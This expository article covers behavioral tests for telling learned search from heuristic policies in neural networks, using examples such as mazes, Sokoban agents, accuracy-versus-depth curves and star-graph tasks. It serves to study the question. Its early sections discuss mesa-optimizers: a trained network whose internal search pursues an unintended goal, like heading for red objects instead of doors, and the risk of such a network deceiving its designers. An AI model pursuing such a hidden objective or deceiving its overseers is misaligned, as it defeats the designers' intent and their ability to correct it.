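# Behavioral tests for telling learned search from heuristic policies in neural networks

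## Search, heuristics and what can be seen from outside

Learned search is a search procedure that a neural network acquires in training, rather than one written by a programmer. Some game-playing systems use hand-written search. MuZero, for instance, runs a hand-written tree search over a learned model of its game. Other networks have no such component and still solve puzzles that people solve by thinking ahead. Such a network may compare possible futures internally, or it may have learned many patterns that link situations to good moves. Behavioral tests try to tell the two apart from outputs alone. A tester makes the problems deeper or larger, allows more computation, moves the goal or changes the rules, and records how performance changes.

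### One maze, two solvers

In the maze below, S is the start, F a fork, X the exit and # a wall.

```
#######
###.#.#
#S.F#X#
###...#
#######
```

One agent, the searcher, works out where each branch leads from the fork at F. Going up ends at a wall after one step, while going down, right, right and up reaches the exit. The agent scores the two outcomes and goes down. A second agent was trained on thousands of mazes in which the lower branch was always the open one, and it learned the rule "at a fork, go down". Both agents make the same six moves, so an observer who records only the moves cannot tell them apart.

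In reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward), a policy maps what an agent has observed so far to a probability for each available action. Both agents have a policy in this sense, because the definition covers any method of computing the action. A heuristic policy is a learned mapping from situation to action that the agent applies without comparing candidate futures. A plan is a sequence of future actions that the agent represents in advance. Search means generating several candidate plans or partial plans, evaluating their predicted outcomes, and choosing among them.

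If a tester moves the block from the upper corridor to the lower one, the way out leads up from the fork. The searcher goes up, and the other agent walks into a dead end. But a slightly richer rule solves both mazes: "go down if the square diagonally up from the fork is a wall, otherwise go up". That rule depends on a single square and involves no comparison of futures. The tester could defeat it by lengthening the corridors and putting the block several squares beyond the fork, but a still richer rule might then succeed.

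### Search as a fact about internal structure

Much of the interest in learned search goes back to *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019). The paper defines an optimizer as a system that internally searches a space of possible outputs, policies, plans or strategies for elements that score high on an objective function "explicitly represented within the system". A trained network that qualifies is a mesa-optimizer, and the training procedure that produced it is the base optimizer. By this definition, whether a system is an optimizer depends on the algorithm it runs, not on its input-output behavior. A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle, but it isn't an optimizer because it does no search; the human who designed it did the optimizing. By the same standard, the searcher in the maze is an optimizer and the agent with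 the "go down" rule is not, however similar their moves are. A behavioral test can therefore provide only indirect evidence of whether a system is an optimizer.

Alignment researchers, who try to make AI systems pursue the goals their designers intend, want to detect learned search because a network that searches has an objective that nobody specified. Hubinger and colleagues give the example of an agent rewarded for reaching doors in mazes where every door is red, so "reach a door" and "reach something red" earn the same reward. In a maze with blue doors and red objects that are not doors, a network whose search aims at red things would navigate skillfully to the wrong place. *Searching for Searching for Search* (Hudson, 2024) adds that finding the search process might reveal the network's goal or even let engineers replace it. It also argues that firm evidence of no search would suggest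 a limited ability to generalize, which would make deception less likely. These arguments assume that a network that searches has a coherent objective. Hubinger and colleagues state this assumption and say it is unclear whether search is necessary or sufficient for the danger they describe.

They also offer a toy model of when training should produce search and when it should produce heuristics. Suppose an environment has N different instances, each of which needs a completely distinct policy. Training has P bits of optimization power to spend, where one bit halves the space of candidates. Finding a network that applies x bits of search of its own to each instance costs f(x) bits. The remainder, P − f(x), goes into tuning heuristics and has to spread over all N instances, so each instance receives

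(P − f(x))/N + x

bits in total. As N grows, the heuristic term shrinks and the search term does not, so training that maximizes the sum will tend toward a larger x. Tic-tac-toe needs only a few rules. Chess and Go, with their diverse and branching positions, are where one would expect search to pay. Hubinger and colleagues admit that the assumptions are questionable, and they name a pressure in the other direction: a penalty on running time favors heuristics that training has computed beforehand. The model gives some reason to look for learned search in puzzles with huge numbers of distinct levels. It gives no reason to assume that search is there.

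### Having a plan and comparing plans

A network can represent a plan without having compared it with alternatives. *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues, 2024) makes this distinction. Earlier work had claimed that a puzzle-solving network planned, but had not precisely defined planning. Under the paper's definition, a network causally represents a plan if a simple model, such as logistic regression, can predict the network's future actions from its internal state with sufficient accuracy, and if altering that state alters the plan accordingly. Search also requires the network to represent several complete or partial plans, evaluate their predicted outcomes, and select the plan with the highest value. A network might recognize the maze above on arrival and store "right, right, down, right, right, up" in memory. It would meet both conditions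 for representing a plan without having evaluated any other route.

The researchers found a plan that predicted the network's actions about 50 steps ahead, but concluded, with low confidence, that the network did not perform explicit search, because they could find no representation of how good each competing plan was. Several of them have since moved toward the opposite view. *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) describes competing path segments, the strongest of which suppresses the others, and calls the network a mesa-optimizer.

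Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, use a definition that falls between the two. An agent plans if it forms plans, evaluates them by predicting their consequences, and lets them influence its actions. An agent that drafts one plan, predicts that it will fail and repairs it meets this definition. Whether it also searches in the stricter sense depends on whether successive drafts count as competing plans. This is hard to tell from outside, because an agent that repairs one draft after another and an agent that compares several side by side could both take longer on harder problems and could both cope with a moved wall.

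### Whether anyone can define search tightly enough

Hubinger and colleagues conceded in a 2019 paper that no general and precise definition of "optimizer" existed. In a 2021 interview on the podcast AXRP, Hubinger called optimization "notoriously difficult to define" and described the paper's definition as very mechanistic.

*Searching for Search* (NicholasKees and janus, 2022) discusses at length the difficulty of deciding what counts as search. Monte Carlo tree search, which explores a branching tree of moves, and A*, which extends the most promising route to a known destination, plainly count. People disagree about evolution and about gradient descent, the method that trains networks by small improving steps. Human search fits the textbook cases badly. A chess player often looks for threats, which any acceptable plan will have to answer, before listing any sequence of moves. A network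 that worked this way might hold only candidate threats, and an investigator who looked for candidate solutions would miss the search. *Clarifying mesa-optimization*, a post from a 2022 training program for alignment researchers, likewise questions whether to expect an "optimization module" separate from the rest of the network.

Hudson tried to supply the missing definition of search by comparing three procedures: generating random options and keeping the best, modifying a single option step by step, and starting from every option and discarding half in each round. To cover all three, search has to be defined as a process that generates sets of options (for actions, outcomes or points in between), uses them to generate new sets, and ends by choosing one action. Hudson calls this definition useless because it is far too broad to guide anyone inspecting a network. Search is also hard to separate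 from heuristics, since a thermostat follows a fixed rule but can also be described as searching over the options "up" and "down". Hudson suggests looking instead for substeps such as generating, evaluating or eliminating options, each of which is easier to define than search as a whole.

The dispute over how to define search is less of a problem for behavioral tests than for attempts to find search inside a network. A tester needs only a prediction that follows from some definite family of procedures, not a definition that covers every case. For example, a procedure that computes consequences one step at a time must take more steps on a deeper problem. Negative results are therefore limited, because a network that fails a test built around tree search may be searching in some other way.

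### The behaviourist proposal

Guez, Mirza and colleagues (2019), in *An Investigation of Model-Free Planning*, take what they call a "behaviourist approach", which treats planning as a property of how an agent interacts with its environment, whatever its inner workings. They observe that many definitions of planning require explicit deliberation with a model of the environment, and so give more weight to the look-ahead than to the foresight it produces. They ask whether a definition should deny that a deep network is, in effect, planning if it has learned from examples to emulate a planning process almost perfectly.

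Training a network to reproduce a search program's choices without running the search is usually called distillation of search. If the copy matched the program on every possible input, no behavioral test could tell them apart, and someone who cared only about results would have no reason to mind. But real copies learn from a limited range of examples and may behave differently from the original outside that range. The worry about blue doors and red objects concerns such unfamiliar situations.

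Guez and colleagues propose three properties by which to judge planning:

- **Generalization.** A simple learned function will struggle to predict the value of every chess position, whereas a planner can compute what it needs for the position at hand.
- **Data efficiency.** The rules of a game are often quicker to learn than the value of each position, so a planner should need fewer examples.
- **Use of thinking time.** A planner should do better the longer it thinks. One way to test this is to add thinking steps, time steps in which the agent sees the same observation again and its action has no effect.

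Guez and colleagues tested their agents mainly on Sokoban, a puzzle in which an agent walks around a small grid and pushes boxes onto targets. The standard levels measure 10 by 10 squares, including a one-square wall around the edge, and contain four boxes and four targets. The agent can move up, down, left or right, and moving into a box pushes it one square if the square behind it is free. The agent cannot pull boxes, so a box in a corner stays there, and the level is lost if that corner is not a target. A greedy player who pushes the first box onto the nearest target may also block the only way to another. Guez and colleagues generated the levels automatically, including about 900,000 for training, and graded them as unfiltered, medium or hard according to which levels successively stronger agents failed to solve.

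The network that they trained on these levels is the Deep Repeated ConvLSTM, or DRC. Its building block is a module with a memory laid out as a grid that matches the board, so that each square has its own set of stored numbers. The module updates every square by the same small calculation on that square and its neighbors, and a pooled summary carries some information across the whole board at once. A DRC(D, N) stacks D such modules, each with its own weights, and runs the entire stack N times before each move. If s is the memory, i the encoded picture of the board and f one run through the stack, then for N = 3 the memory after time step t is

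s(t) = f(f(f(s(t−1), i(t)), i(t)), i(t)).

DRC(3,3), the most studied version, performs nine layers of computation in sequence for each move and carries its memory over to the next move. A final stage turns the result into a probability for each action and an estimate of future reward. Training was model-free, meaning that the network was given no model of what its actions lead to, and nothing in the design represents a search tree or a simulated future.

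DRC(3,3) did well on all three properties, but some are more informative than others. After a billion steps of training, it solved 99% of unseen levels from the unfiltered set. A ResNet, a deep network without recurrence, solved 96%, and a plain convolutional network solved 92%, so success on new levels does little to distinguish a planner from other networks. The networks differed more clearly in data efficiency. When trained on only 10,000 levels, DRC(3,3) did 6.5 percentage points worse on test levels than on training levels, while the smaller DRC(1,1) did 33.5 points worse. But DRC(3,3) also had more weights and used about three times the computation, either of which might explain part of the gap. Data efficiency is also a property of learning, so a tester who has only the trained network cannot measure it. Adding thinking steps before the first move also raised the success rate. Bush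 and colleagues accept that DRC agents behave as if they plan, but reply that complex learned heuristics might also produce such behavior.

### Three places where search could happen

Search takes a series of dependent steps, and a network's design limits where those steps can happen. The limit is tightest within a single forward pass, which is one run through the network's layers with no intermediate text written out. In a transformer, the design behind most language models, information within a pass moves only upward from layer to layer. NicholasKees and janus point out that this sets a hard limit on the number of serial steps. The layers also share no weights, so if several stages need the same routine, such as one for evaluating a position, the network has to learn it separately for each. A single pass is therefore poorly suited to search that expands one position after another, though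 it might be able to run a shallow search or one that handles several options in parallel.

Recurrence relaxes the limit because a recurrent network applies the same weights repeatedly to its own earlier state. Training needs to produce an evaluation routine only once for the network to use it at every repetition, and memory can keep partial results from one move to the next. Hubinger and colleagues expected this ability to store and recall information to favor learned search. The DRC has such memory by design, and each thinking step gives DRC(3,3) nine more layers of computation.

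The third place search can happen is in the chain of thought, the text that a language model writes before its answer. The model takes its own earlier words as input, so the cap on serial steps applies to each word separately, and the whole answer can draw on many passes. A commenter under Hudson's post observed that a user can ask a language model to list ten options, rate them and pick the best. This is search across written words, and it can happen whether or not anything like search happens within each pass.

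How a tester can give a network extra computation, meaning more processing of the same problem without new information, depends on the kind of network. A recurrent network can run for more repetitions, and a model that reasons in text can write more words. A transformer that must answer in one pass can't be given extra computation, so the tester has to rely on other changes.

### What makes a pattern evidence

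A behavioral signature is a pattern in a network's outputs, under a controlled change, that one would expect from search but not from heuristics. A pattern supports search only to the extent that it is more likely under search than under heuristics. If both would produce it equally often, it is not evidence of search, even if it looks like thinking ahead. The 99% success rate on new Sokoban levels is consistent with search, but it is weak evidence because the ResNet came close to the same rate.

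A confound is another cause that produces or hides the same pattern. In the maze, success after the wall has moved is strong evidence against the rule "go down" but no evidence against the rule that depends on the diagonal square. Confounds can also make a searcher look like a heuristic agent. A searcher that can compute only two steps ahead will fail when the block lies five squares beyond the fork, but this failure is little evidence about whether it compares futures at shorter range. Before running a test, the tester has to work out which heuristics training could plausibly have produced, how far ahead that network could search, and what each heuristic and the search would do when the wall moves.

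## How accuracy should fall as problems get deeper

The simplest behavioral test is to give a network increasingly deep problems and record how often it succeeds. A network that searches has limited computation, so its accuracy should fall beyond some depth. But heuristics also fail on some deep problems, and small random errors accumulate in long answers with any method. A fall in accuracy is therefore evidence of search only if the curve has a different shape from those these other causes would produce.

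### Four ways to make a problem harder

Problem depth is the number of dependent steps a solver must look ahead to choose correctly. Testers who try to vary depth often instead vary solution length, the number of options at each step (branching) or input size.

*SokoBench* (Monti, Nicolini and colleagues, 2026) uses a set of puzzles whose solutions can be long without being deep. Each puzzle is a Sokoban corridor one square wide and 5 to 100 squares long, with the player at one end, the target at the other and a single box in between. The longest takes dozens of moves to solve, but every move is a push in the same direction, and the player never has to compare two options.

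*Reasoning Models Reason Well, Until They Don't* (Rameshkumar, Huang and colleagues, 2025) uses a measure called lookahead for problems about finding a path through a network of linked nodes. Lookahead is the number of rounds of breadth-first search needed to rule out all but one first step. The search explores every node one step from the start in the first round, every node two steps away in the second, and so on. Suppose node 5 leads to nodes 3 and 4, node 3 leads to 6, and node 4 leads to 1. A search for a path from 5 to 6 needs two rounds to show that 3 is the right first step, so the lookahead is 2. If the nodes form a single chain, the lookahead is 1 however far away the goal is, because there is only one way to go.

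In the Tower of Hanoi, a player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, using a third peg, one disk at a time and never placing a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution for N disks has 2^N − 1 moves, so adding a disk roughly doubles the solution's length while barely lengthening the puzzle's description. How far a player must look ahead depends on what they know. A simple rule gives every move, and a player who has learned it does not need to look ahead.

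Input size can have little effect on accuracy. *Video Models Reason Early* (2026) describes tests of models that solve a maze by generating a video of a path through it. On mazes of the same size, the success rate was 7.5% when the goal was always in the far corner and 62.2% when it was placed at random, often closer to the start. The models reliably solved paths of up to nine steps even on large grids, but succeeded less than 10% of the time at 13 steps or more. These results separate the effect of path length from that of grid size, but not from that of depth, because a longer path through a maze usually passes more wrong turns.

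### What a limited search budget predicts

Suppose a solver has b options at each step and examines every sequence of d steps. It has to look at b + b² + … + b^d positions, and the last term makes up most of the sum. If it can afford only B positions, the greatest depth it can reach is roughly

d = log_b(B).

With a budget of a million positions, a solver with 4 options per step, as in Sokoban, searches about 10 steps ahead. With 30 options, roughly as many as in a typical chess position, it searches about 4 steps ahead. Doubling the budget adds log_b(2) steps, where b is the number of options per step. This is half a step for b = 4 and about 0.2 of a step for b = 30.

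Accuracy should therefore stay high up to a certain depth and then drop. It need not drop to zero, because a solver that can't search deep enough can still guess, and if one of b options is correct, it will be right 1/b of the time. Rameshkumar and colleagues saw such a floor when they asked language models for only the next step of a proof. On deep problems, accuracy was around one half with two possible steps and around one quarter with four. The depth at which accuracy drops should also depend on the number of options per step. Going from 2 options to 16 should cut the reachable depth to a quarter, because one step with 16 options creates as many paths as four steps with 2.

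Real search would follow this pattern less exactly. A solver that discards half of 30 options without examining them has an effective b of 15, so it can search about 5 steps ahead with a million positions instead of 4. A solver that can estimate well how promising an unfinished position is can also find the right move even when the solution lies beyond the limit. Problems of the same depth also differ in branching, so average accuracy over many of them will fall gradually, whereas accuracy on a single type of problem would drop suddenly. Finally, the formula assumes that the options multiply at every step, but in the path-finding problems of Rameshkumar and colleagues, the number of branches includes only the links that leave the starting node. The work of searching such a network grows in proportion to its size, so the logarithm does not apply.

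### What heuristics predict

A heuristic policy doesn't compute future steps, so depth alone shouldn't affect its accuracy. Its accuracy should rise with a problem's similarity to the training problems, so it may solve a familiar deep problem but fail on an unfamiliar shallow one.

In *Disentangling generalization and memorization in large language models using chess*, Pleiss, Schiffer and von Weizsäcker (2026) asked language models for the best move in 1,500 chess positions, divided equally into three groups by familiarity. The familiar positions had each occurred at least 1,000 times in a database of master games. The intermediate ones came from playing ten random moves for each side from the normal starting position. The unfamiliar ones had pieces placed at random, excluding only illegal arrangements. Move quality fell as the positions became less familiar. On the unfamiliar positions,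 models that did little or no written reasoning played about as badly as a program choosing legal moves at random.

This is the gradient that heuristics should produce, but the researchers did not hold depth constant, and a scattered position may need more calculation than a standard opening. The illegal moves are better evidence, because their rate rose sharply as positions became less familiar, even though the rules are the same on every board and checking a move's legality takes at most one step of lookahead. But the models received each position as a line of text, so they may have misread unusual boards rather than misapplied the rules.

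Outside such experiments, deeper problems are usually also less familiar to the model. Rameshkumar and colleagues measured lookahead in large real-world networks, including one built from the knowledge base Wikidata. In the Wikidata network, a lookahead of 100 was at the 99th percentile, and the models' accuracy also dropped at lookaheads of roughly 100 to 200. A model would fail there if it ran out of computation, but also if its training had included few problems that deep.

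When a network is trained from scratch, or on a known set of puzzles, researchers can tell which test problems go beyond its training. In *Recurrent Reasoning on Symbolic Puzzles with Sequence Models*, Mannem, Mahjabin and colleagues (2026) trained small language models on puzzles with 1 to 7 pieces and tested them on 8 to 10. In Block World, a puzzle about rearranging stacks of blocks, the best model solved 97% of unseen puzzles within the training range, then 84%, 84% and 75% at 8, 9 and 10 blocks. Another model solved 21% to 25% within the range and none beyond it. A sudden drop exactly at the edge of the training range suggests that a model depends on familiar problems. The better model's gentler decline is not evidence of search, because a rule that relies on a few local features can work as well on ten blocks as on seven. For example, checking whether a block can move requires looking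 only at the top of its stack.

### How small errors add up

Suppose that a solver knows exactly what to do but makes a mistake at each step with probability e, independently of every other step. The chance of completing L steps without a mistake is

(1 − e)^L.

With e = 0.01, the solver gets 99 steps in 100 right. The table applies this rate to the Tower of Hanoi and to Checkers Jumping, in which N red and N blue checkers in a row have to swap sides. The shortest solution to Checkers Jumping has (N + 1)² − 1 moves.

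| N | Hanoi: moves | Hanoi: accuracy | Checkers: moves | Checkers: accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 7 | 93% | 15 | 86% |
| 5 | 31 | 73% | 35 | 70% |
| 7 | 127 | 28% | 63 | 53% |
| 9 | 511 | 0.6% | 99 | 37% |

The solver has the same error rate per move throughout the table, and it never searches. Its accuracy on the Tower of Hanoi collapses as disks are added, because each disk roughly doubles the number of moves and therefore the chances to make an error. On Checkers Jumping, its accuracy declines gradually. A tester can check whether the error rate per move is constant by plotting the logarithm of accuracy against the number of moves, which gives a straight line if it is.

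The assumption of independent errors is most plausible when a fresh run of the model handles each move. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) used this setup for the Tower of Hanoi. Each run received the strategy, the current position and the previous move, and returned one move and the resulting position. The error rate per move stayed about the same as the number of disks increased. With several runs voting on each move, the system solved the puzzle with 20 disks, which takes over a million moves. Because the prompt supplied the strategy, the experiment tested how well the model carried out a rule.

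When a single model works through the whole task, the error rate does not stay constant. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) reports that models were almost perfect at looking up a number or adding two numbers in isolation, but when they had to keep a running total, their accuracy on each turn fell slowly as the turns accumulated. A rising error rate makes accuracy fall faster than the formula predicts. *Beyond Exponential Decay* (Arbuzov, 2025) argues on theoretical grounds that accuracy should decline more slowly than an exponential if most of the risk of error lies at a few decisive points in a long text.

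The Sokoban corridors are another reason for doubt. Monti and colleagues found high accuracy on short corridors, a rapid decline on intermediate ones and complete failure on long ones, with performance consistently degrading beyond about 25 moves. They suggest that (1 − p)^length may explain this pattern, where p is the chance of miscounting at each step. But under that formula, accuracy has no plateau and falls fastest at the start. An error rate of 8% per move, for example, would leave less than 2% accuracy at 50 moves, but only about 66% at 5 moves. Each extra square also adds only one move, so the formula would not produce the sharp drop it does in the Tower of Hanoi, where each extra disk roughly doubles the number of moves.

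### A model of correlated errors

Raju and Netrapalli (2026), in *A Model of Errors in Transformers*, derive a curve that does have a plateau. They consider tasks with a single correct output that a model can produce by repeating a simple operation, such as adding two long numbers digit by digit. They define the task's complexity, c, as the number of tokens (symbols or pieces of words) the model has to process, and in practice they use the length of the input or output.

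Their derivation rests on four assumptions:

- On a given task, the language model behaves like a small transformer that differs only slightly in its parameters from an ideal one that never makes mistakes.
- Before each output token, the model's internal result differs from the ideal result by an error vector, and the model writes a wrong token if the length of that vector exceeds a threshold τ.
- The largest error vector in the course of an answer has q components, which correspond to the directions of plausible wrong tokens. Each component follows a normal distribution with mean zero and variance v.
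- The variance grows with complexity as v = σ²c^(2α), where σ and α do not depend on c.

The last assumption comes from attention, the operation that sets how much each earlier token influences a transformer's next one. In these tasks only a few tokens matter at any step, but slightly wrong parameters let all the others contribute small errors. If these errors were independent, the variance of their sum would grow in proportion to c, giving α = 1/2. If the context repeats the same few symbols, as a long number does, the errors tend to point the same way and the variance grows as c², giving α = 1, the value Raju and Netrapalli use.

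An answer is correct when its largest error vector stays below the threshold. Writing r for qσ²/τ², the probability of this is

a = γ(q/2, q/(2rc^(2α))) / Γ(q/2),

where γ(s, y) is the integral of t^(s−1)e^(−t) from 0 to y, called the incomplete gamma function, and Γ(s) is the same integral taken to infinity. The parameter r acts as a noise rate and determines how early the decline comes, while q determines how sharp it is.

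Raju and Netrapalli reject the formula for independent errors because it does not fit their data well and because their account of attention gives a reason to expect correlated errors. The model uses the same parameters throughout the answer, so a token it represents wrongly at the beginning distorts every later step.

For q = 2 and α = 1 the integral is easy, and the formula reduces to

a = 1 − exp(−1/(rc²)).

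The table shows this curve for r = 0.0001, next to an independent-error curve chosen to agree with it at c = 100.

| c | Correlated errors | Independent errors |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 98% | 80% |
| 100 | 63% | 63% |
| 200 | 22% | 40% |
| 400 | 6% | 16% |

Correlated errors barely reduce accuracy on short tasks, then make it fall faster. When c is large, y is small and e^(−t) is close to 1 throughout the integral, so γ(s, y) is approximately y^s/s. Substituting s = q/2 and y = q/(2rc^(2α)) gives an accuracy proportional to c^(−αq), or c^(−q) when α = 1. With α = 1 and q = 2, doubling c should divide the accuracy by about four, and it does between 200 and 400. The main text of the paper gives the exponent as −2αq, which is twice the correct value, but the expansion in its appendix agrees with −αq. This slow tail could in principle distinguish correlated from independent errors, but the two curves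 in the table do not cross again until c is about 1,000, where both are near 1% and 200 trials would yield only about two successes.

The formula can also produce nearly the same accuracy curve as a solver with a fixed search budget. As q increases, random variation in the length of the error vector matters less, and the curve approaches a step, with accuracy near 100% below c = 1/√r and near zero above it.

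### How well the model fits

Raju and Netrapalli tested the formula on Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek R1, all of which wrote out reasoning before answering. They used about 200,000 prompts, usually 200 per model at each level of complexity. The eight tasks were reversing a list, applying a chain of linear operations, choosing non-adjacent elements of a list to maximize their sum, solving the Tower of Hanoi, adding decimal numbers, adding them by a prescribed procedure, adding binary numbers, and multiplying a long number by 7,869.

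The Tower of Hanoi test was designed to require no search. The prompt gave a rule for working out which disk to move at move n from the binary form of n, along with the order in which each disk visits the pegs. The researchers also labeled the ten disks in random order so that a memorized solution would not help. They asked for the first c moves and varied c, which changed the length of the answer but not the size of the puzzle. Accuracy still collapsed as c grew, much as it had in *The Illusion of Thinking* (2025), which treated such a collapse as a limit on reasoning. The fitted parameters imply that accuracy fell to around 60% at about 34 of the solution's 1,023 moves for DeepSeek R1, 62 for Flash and 115 for Pro.

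The formula fitted almost every combination of task and model. It somewhat overestimated Flash's accuracy on short lists in the reversal task, and it failed completely for Pro on ordinary addition, where the errors were erratic. Raju and Netrapalli suspect that Pro used different methods for numbers of different lengths, which would violate their first assumption. When they made Pro follow a fixed procedure, the formula fitted again.

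A good fit supports the shape of the curve more strongly than it supports the underlying mechanism. Each combination of task and model had its own r and q, and adjusting two numbers can match many smooth declines. On average, α = 1/2 fitted the data as well as α = 1. Raju and Netrapalli preferred α = 1 because it gave smaller values of q, which they could interpret as the number of plausible wrong tokens. Even then, this interpretation is sometimes strained. The fitted values of q for binary addition range from 5.2 to 9.5, although a binary digit has only one wrong alternative.

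Changing the prompt gives better evidence for the mechanism. If the trouble is attention to irrelevant tokens, giving each digit a distinct label should help. Raju and Netrapalli had Flash rewrite the numbers as polynomials, so that the digit in the k-th place appeared next to x^k, and its multiplication accuracy rose above that of Pro with the ordinary prompt. The new prompt also made Flash write out more intermediate results, which might account for some of the gain. Whatever the cause, the accuracy curve moved while the multiplication problems stayed the same, so its original position was not a measure of how deep a problem the model could handle.

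### Which features of a curve could discriminate

Accuracy that declines with depth could come from search, heuristics or accumulating error, and so could accuracy that holds steady and then drops sharply. Varying one source of difficulty while holding the others constant gives more useful evidence.

Branching is the most promising factor to vary. If a search budget limits the solver, accuracy should drop sharply at a smaller depth when each step has more options, even if the solution stays the same length. Errors in writing out the solution should not depend on the options that the solver rejects. Rameshkumar and colleagues found that accuracy dropped at smaller lookaheads as the number of branches increased. But more branches also mean more links in the prompt, and a longer prompt contains more irrelevant material that can interfere with attention. A fair comparison would add unconnected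 links to the less branched problems until the prompts were equally long.

Testers can use problems without branching to measure, and then subtract, the part of the decline that has nothing to do with search. Rameshkumar and colleagues gave models single chains of up to 1,536 steps. The models did much better than on networks with two branches, but their accuracy still fell quickly on long chains. All the models were nearly perfect when the prompt listed the links in the order of travel, so the difficulty with shuffled lists was finding the next link. The corridors in Sokoban could serve the same purpose as these chains. Asking for only the next move shortens the written answer, but a model may still have to work through a long chain in its reasoning.

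Some problems get harder and then easier as they grow. In 3-SAT, the solver receives a list of clauses, each naming three true-or-false variables or their negations, and must decide whether some assignment makes every clause true. *Can Large Language Models Reason?* (2024) explains that random problems are hardest near 4.267 clauses per variable and easier on both sides. With few clauses, almost any formula has a solution, and with many, contradictions are quick to find. If a network's errors accumulate, its accuracy should fall steadily as clauses are added, but if it searches, its accuracy should recover past that ratio. In *Have Large Language Models Learned to Reason?*, Hazra, Venturato and colleagues (2025) found that language models were significantly less accurate on the harder problems, and reported that only DeepSeek R1 showed signs of having learned the underlying reasoning.

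But a dip at the threshold does not rule out heuristics. A random formula at that ratio is as likely to have a solution as not, so a rule that counts clauses and answers "yes" below the threshold and "no" above it will also do worst there. Asking for a satisfying assignment removes this shortcut.

The most direct test of the heuristic prediction is to change how familiar a problem looks while keeping its depth fixed. For example, renaming the disks in the Tower of Hanoi leaves every necessary move unchanged. A large drop in accuracy after such a change suggests that the network depends on surface patterns. But a network that searches could also lose accuracy if it uses learned judgments to choose which options to examine, so a small drop is more informative than a large one.

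If a tester can also vary the available computation, the budget formula predicts how far the sharp drop in accuracy should move. With 30 options per step, searching one step deeper takes about five doublings of computation, so an experiment that doubles it only once could miss a real search.

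## Depth and size tests on networks that do not write out their reasoning

A network that must answer without writing out its reasoning has to do any looking ahead inside its layers, so the problem depth at which its accuracy collapses might show how far ahead it can look. Researchers have tested this mainly by asking transformers and language models to find paths through small graphs, and by giving the DRC larger and more crowded Sokoban levels. The limits they found depend heavily on how each network learned its task.

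### Star graphs

A star graph has a central source node and k branches, each a chain of m nodes leading away from the source. The target is the end node of a randomly chosen branch. The network receives a shuffled list of the graph's links, along with the source and the target, and must output the first node on the branch that leads to the target. Because the answer is a single node, errors can't accumulate over a long written solution.

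Here is a graph with k = 3 and m = 3, where the source is 7 and the target is 8.

```
      2 --- 9 --- 4
     /
    7 --- 5 --- 1 --- 8
     \
      6 --- 3 --- 0
```

The network receives only the list 3–0, 7–5, 9–4, 1–8, 7–2, 6–3, 5–1, 2–9, 7–6. The links of the source, 7, narrow the answer to 2, 5 or 6. Nothing close to these nodes distinguishes them, because each has one link to the source and one link outward, all branches are equally long, and the numbering is random. The target, 8, appears only in the link 1–8, and 1 is not a possible answer. A network that can't connect 8 to 5 through 1 can only guess, and will be right 1/k of the time, where k is the number of branches.

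A solver can work in either direction. Going forward, it follows all three branches at once (2-9-4, 5-1-8 and 6-3-0) and picks the one that ends at 8. Going backward, it starts at 8 and looks up its neighbor, 1, and then 1's other neighbor, 5. Node 5 is linked to the source, so it is the answer.

With m = 2, the target is linked directly to the answer. A network can find the one link that contains the target and return the other end, which is simple pattern matching that transformers learn easily. Success at m = 2 is therefore no evidence of looking ahead, and a useful test starts at m = 3.

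### Two results that seemed to conflict

Bachmann and Nagarajan (2024), in *The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction*, introduced the task in a slightly different form, where the network writes the whole path from source to target. They trained a small transformer from scratch, a larger pretrained one (GPT-2 large) and a non-transformer network, Mamba, each on 200,000 graphs. The networks reproduced the training answers perfectly, but on new graphs of the same shape they picked the right branch only about 1/k of the time.

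Bachmann and Nagarajan blame teacher forcing, the standard practice of training a network to predict each item of an answer given the correct earlier items. Once the network sees 7 and 5, it can find the next node by looking up the link that leads from 5, without considering the target. They call this the Clever Hans cheat, after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was reacting to its trainer's involuntary cues. To check for the cheat, they gave the trained networks a random first node. In nearly every case, the networks followed that branch to its end, whether or not the target was there.

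The cheat predicts every node except the first, so only the first node can still be used to train the network to look ahead. If finding that node takes l lookups, and training has to choose each lookup from c candidate operations, there are c^l combinations, and only one does better than guessing. With c = 10 and l = 4, that is one combination in 10,000, and getting three of the four lookups right does no better than getting none right.

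Even networks trained from scratch learned the task when the researchers trained them to write the path from the target back to the source, which made each step a single lookup. The networks could evidently represent a solution that they had not learned through ordinary training. *The Mystery of the Pathological Path-star Task for Language Models* (2024) describes how the original failure was nonetheless proposed as a counterexample to the idea that next-token prediction is enough to learn any task.

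Saparov, Pawar and colleagues (2025), in *Transformers Struggle to Learn to Search*, reported nearly the opposite. They trained a six-layer transformer on 883 million generated examples and asked only for the next node on the path. Their graphs had up to 41 nodes, with one-way links and no loops, and were more varied than stars. They measured difficulty by lookahead, much as Rameshkumar and colleagues did. When the training examples covered lookaheads from 1 to 20 equally often, the network was almost perfect at all of them. When the examples went only up to 12, the network also handled 13 and 14, but nothing deeper.

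Besides the far larger amount of data, two differences could explain the conflict. Asking for one node removes the Clever Hans cheat, because there are no later nodes to copy. A mixture of depths also lets the network learn one lookup on shallow problems and then repeat it on deeper ones.

### Training at a single depth

Xu, Jettkant and Ruis (2026), in *The Depth Ceiling*, removed both the cheat and the stepping stones. Their networks named only the first node, and each training run used a single value of m. They tested graphs with 2, 3, 4, 5 and 10 branches. Because guessing is easier with fewer branches, they converted accuracy a into a skill score,

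skill = (a − 1/k)/(1 − 1/k),

which is 1 for perfect answers and 0 for guessing. A network reached a given depth if its skill beat guessing for at least one number of branches, at the strict significance level of 0.00001.

| Network | How it learned the task | Greatest depth m |
|---|---|---|
| Transformer, 8 layers | 100,000 graphs, from scratch | 3 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | fine-tuned on 10,000 graphs | 3 |
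| Qwen2.5-32B | fine-tuned on 2,000 graphs | 4 |
| Qwen3-8B | fine-tuned on 10,000 graphs | 4 |
| Qwen3-32B | fine-tuned on 2,000 graphs | 5 |
| GPT-4o | fine-tuned on 100 graphs | 5 |
| GPT-5.4 | three solved examples in the prompt | 7 |

The Qwen models are language models with public weights. Xu and colleagues could not fine-tune (further train) GPT-5.4, and they switched off its hidden reasoning so it had to answer directly.

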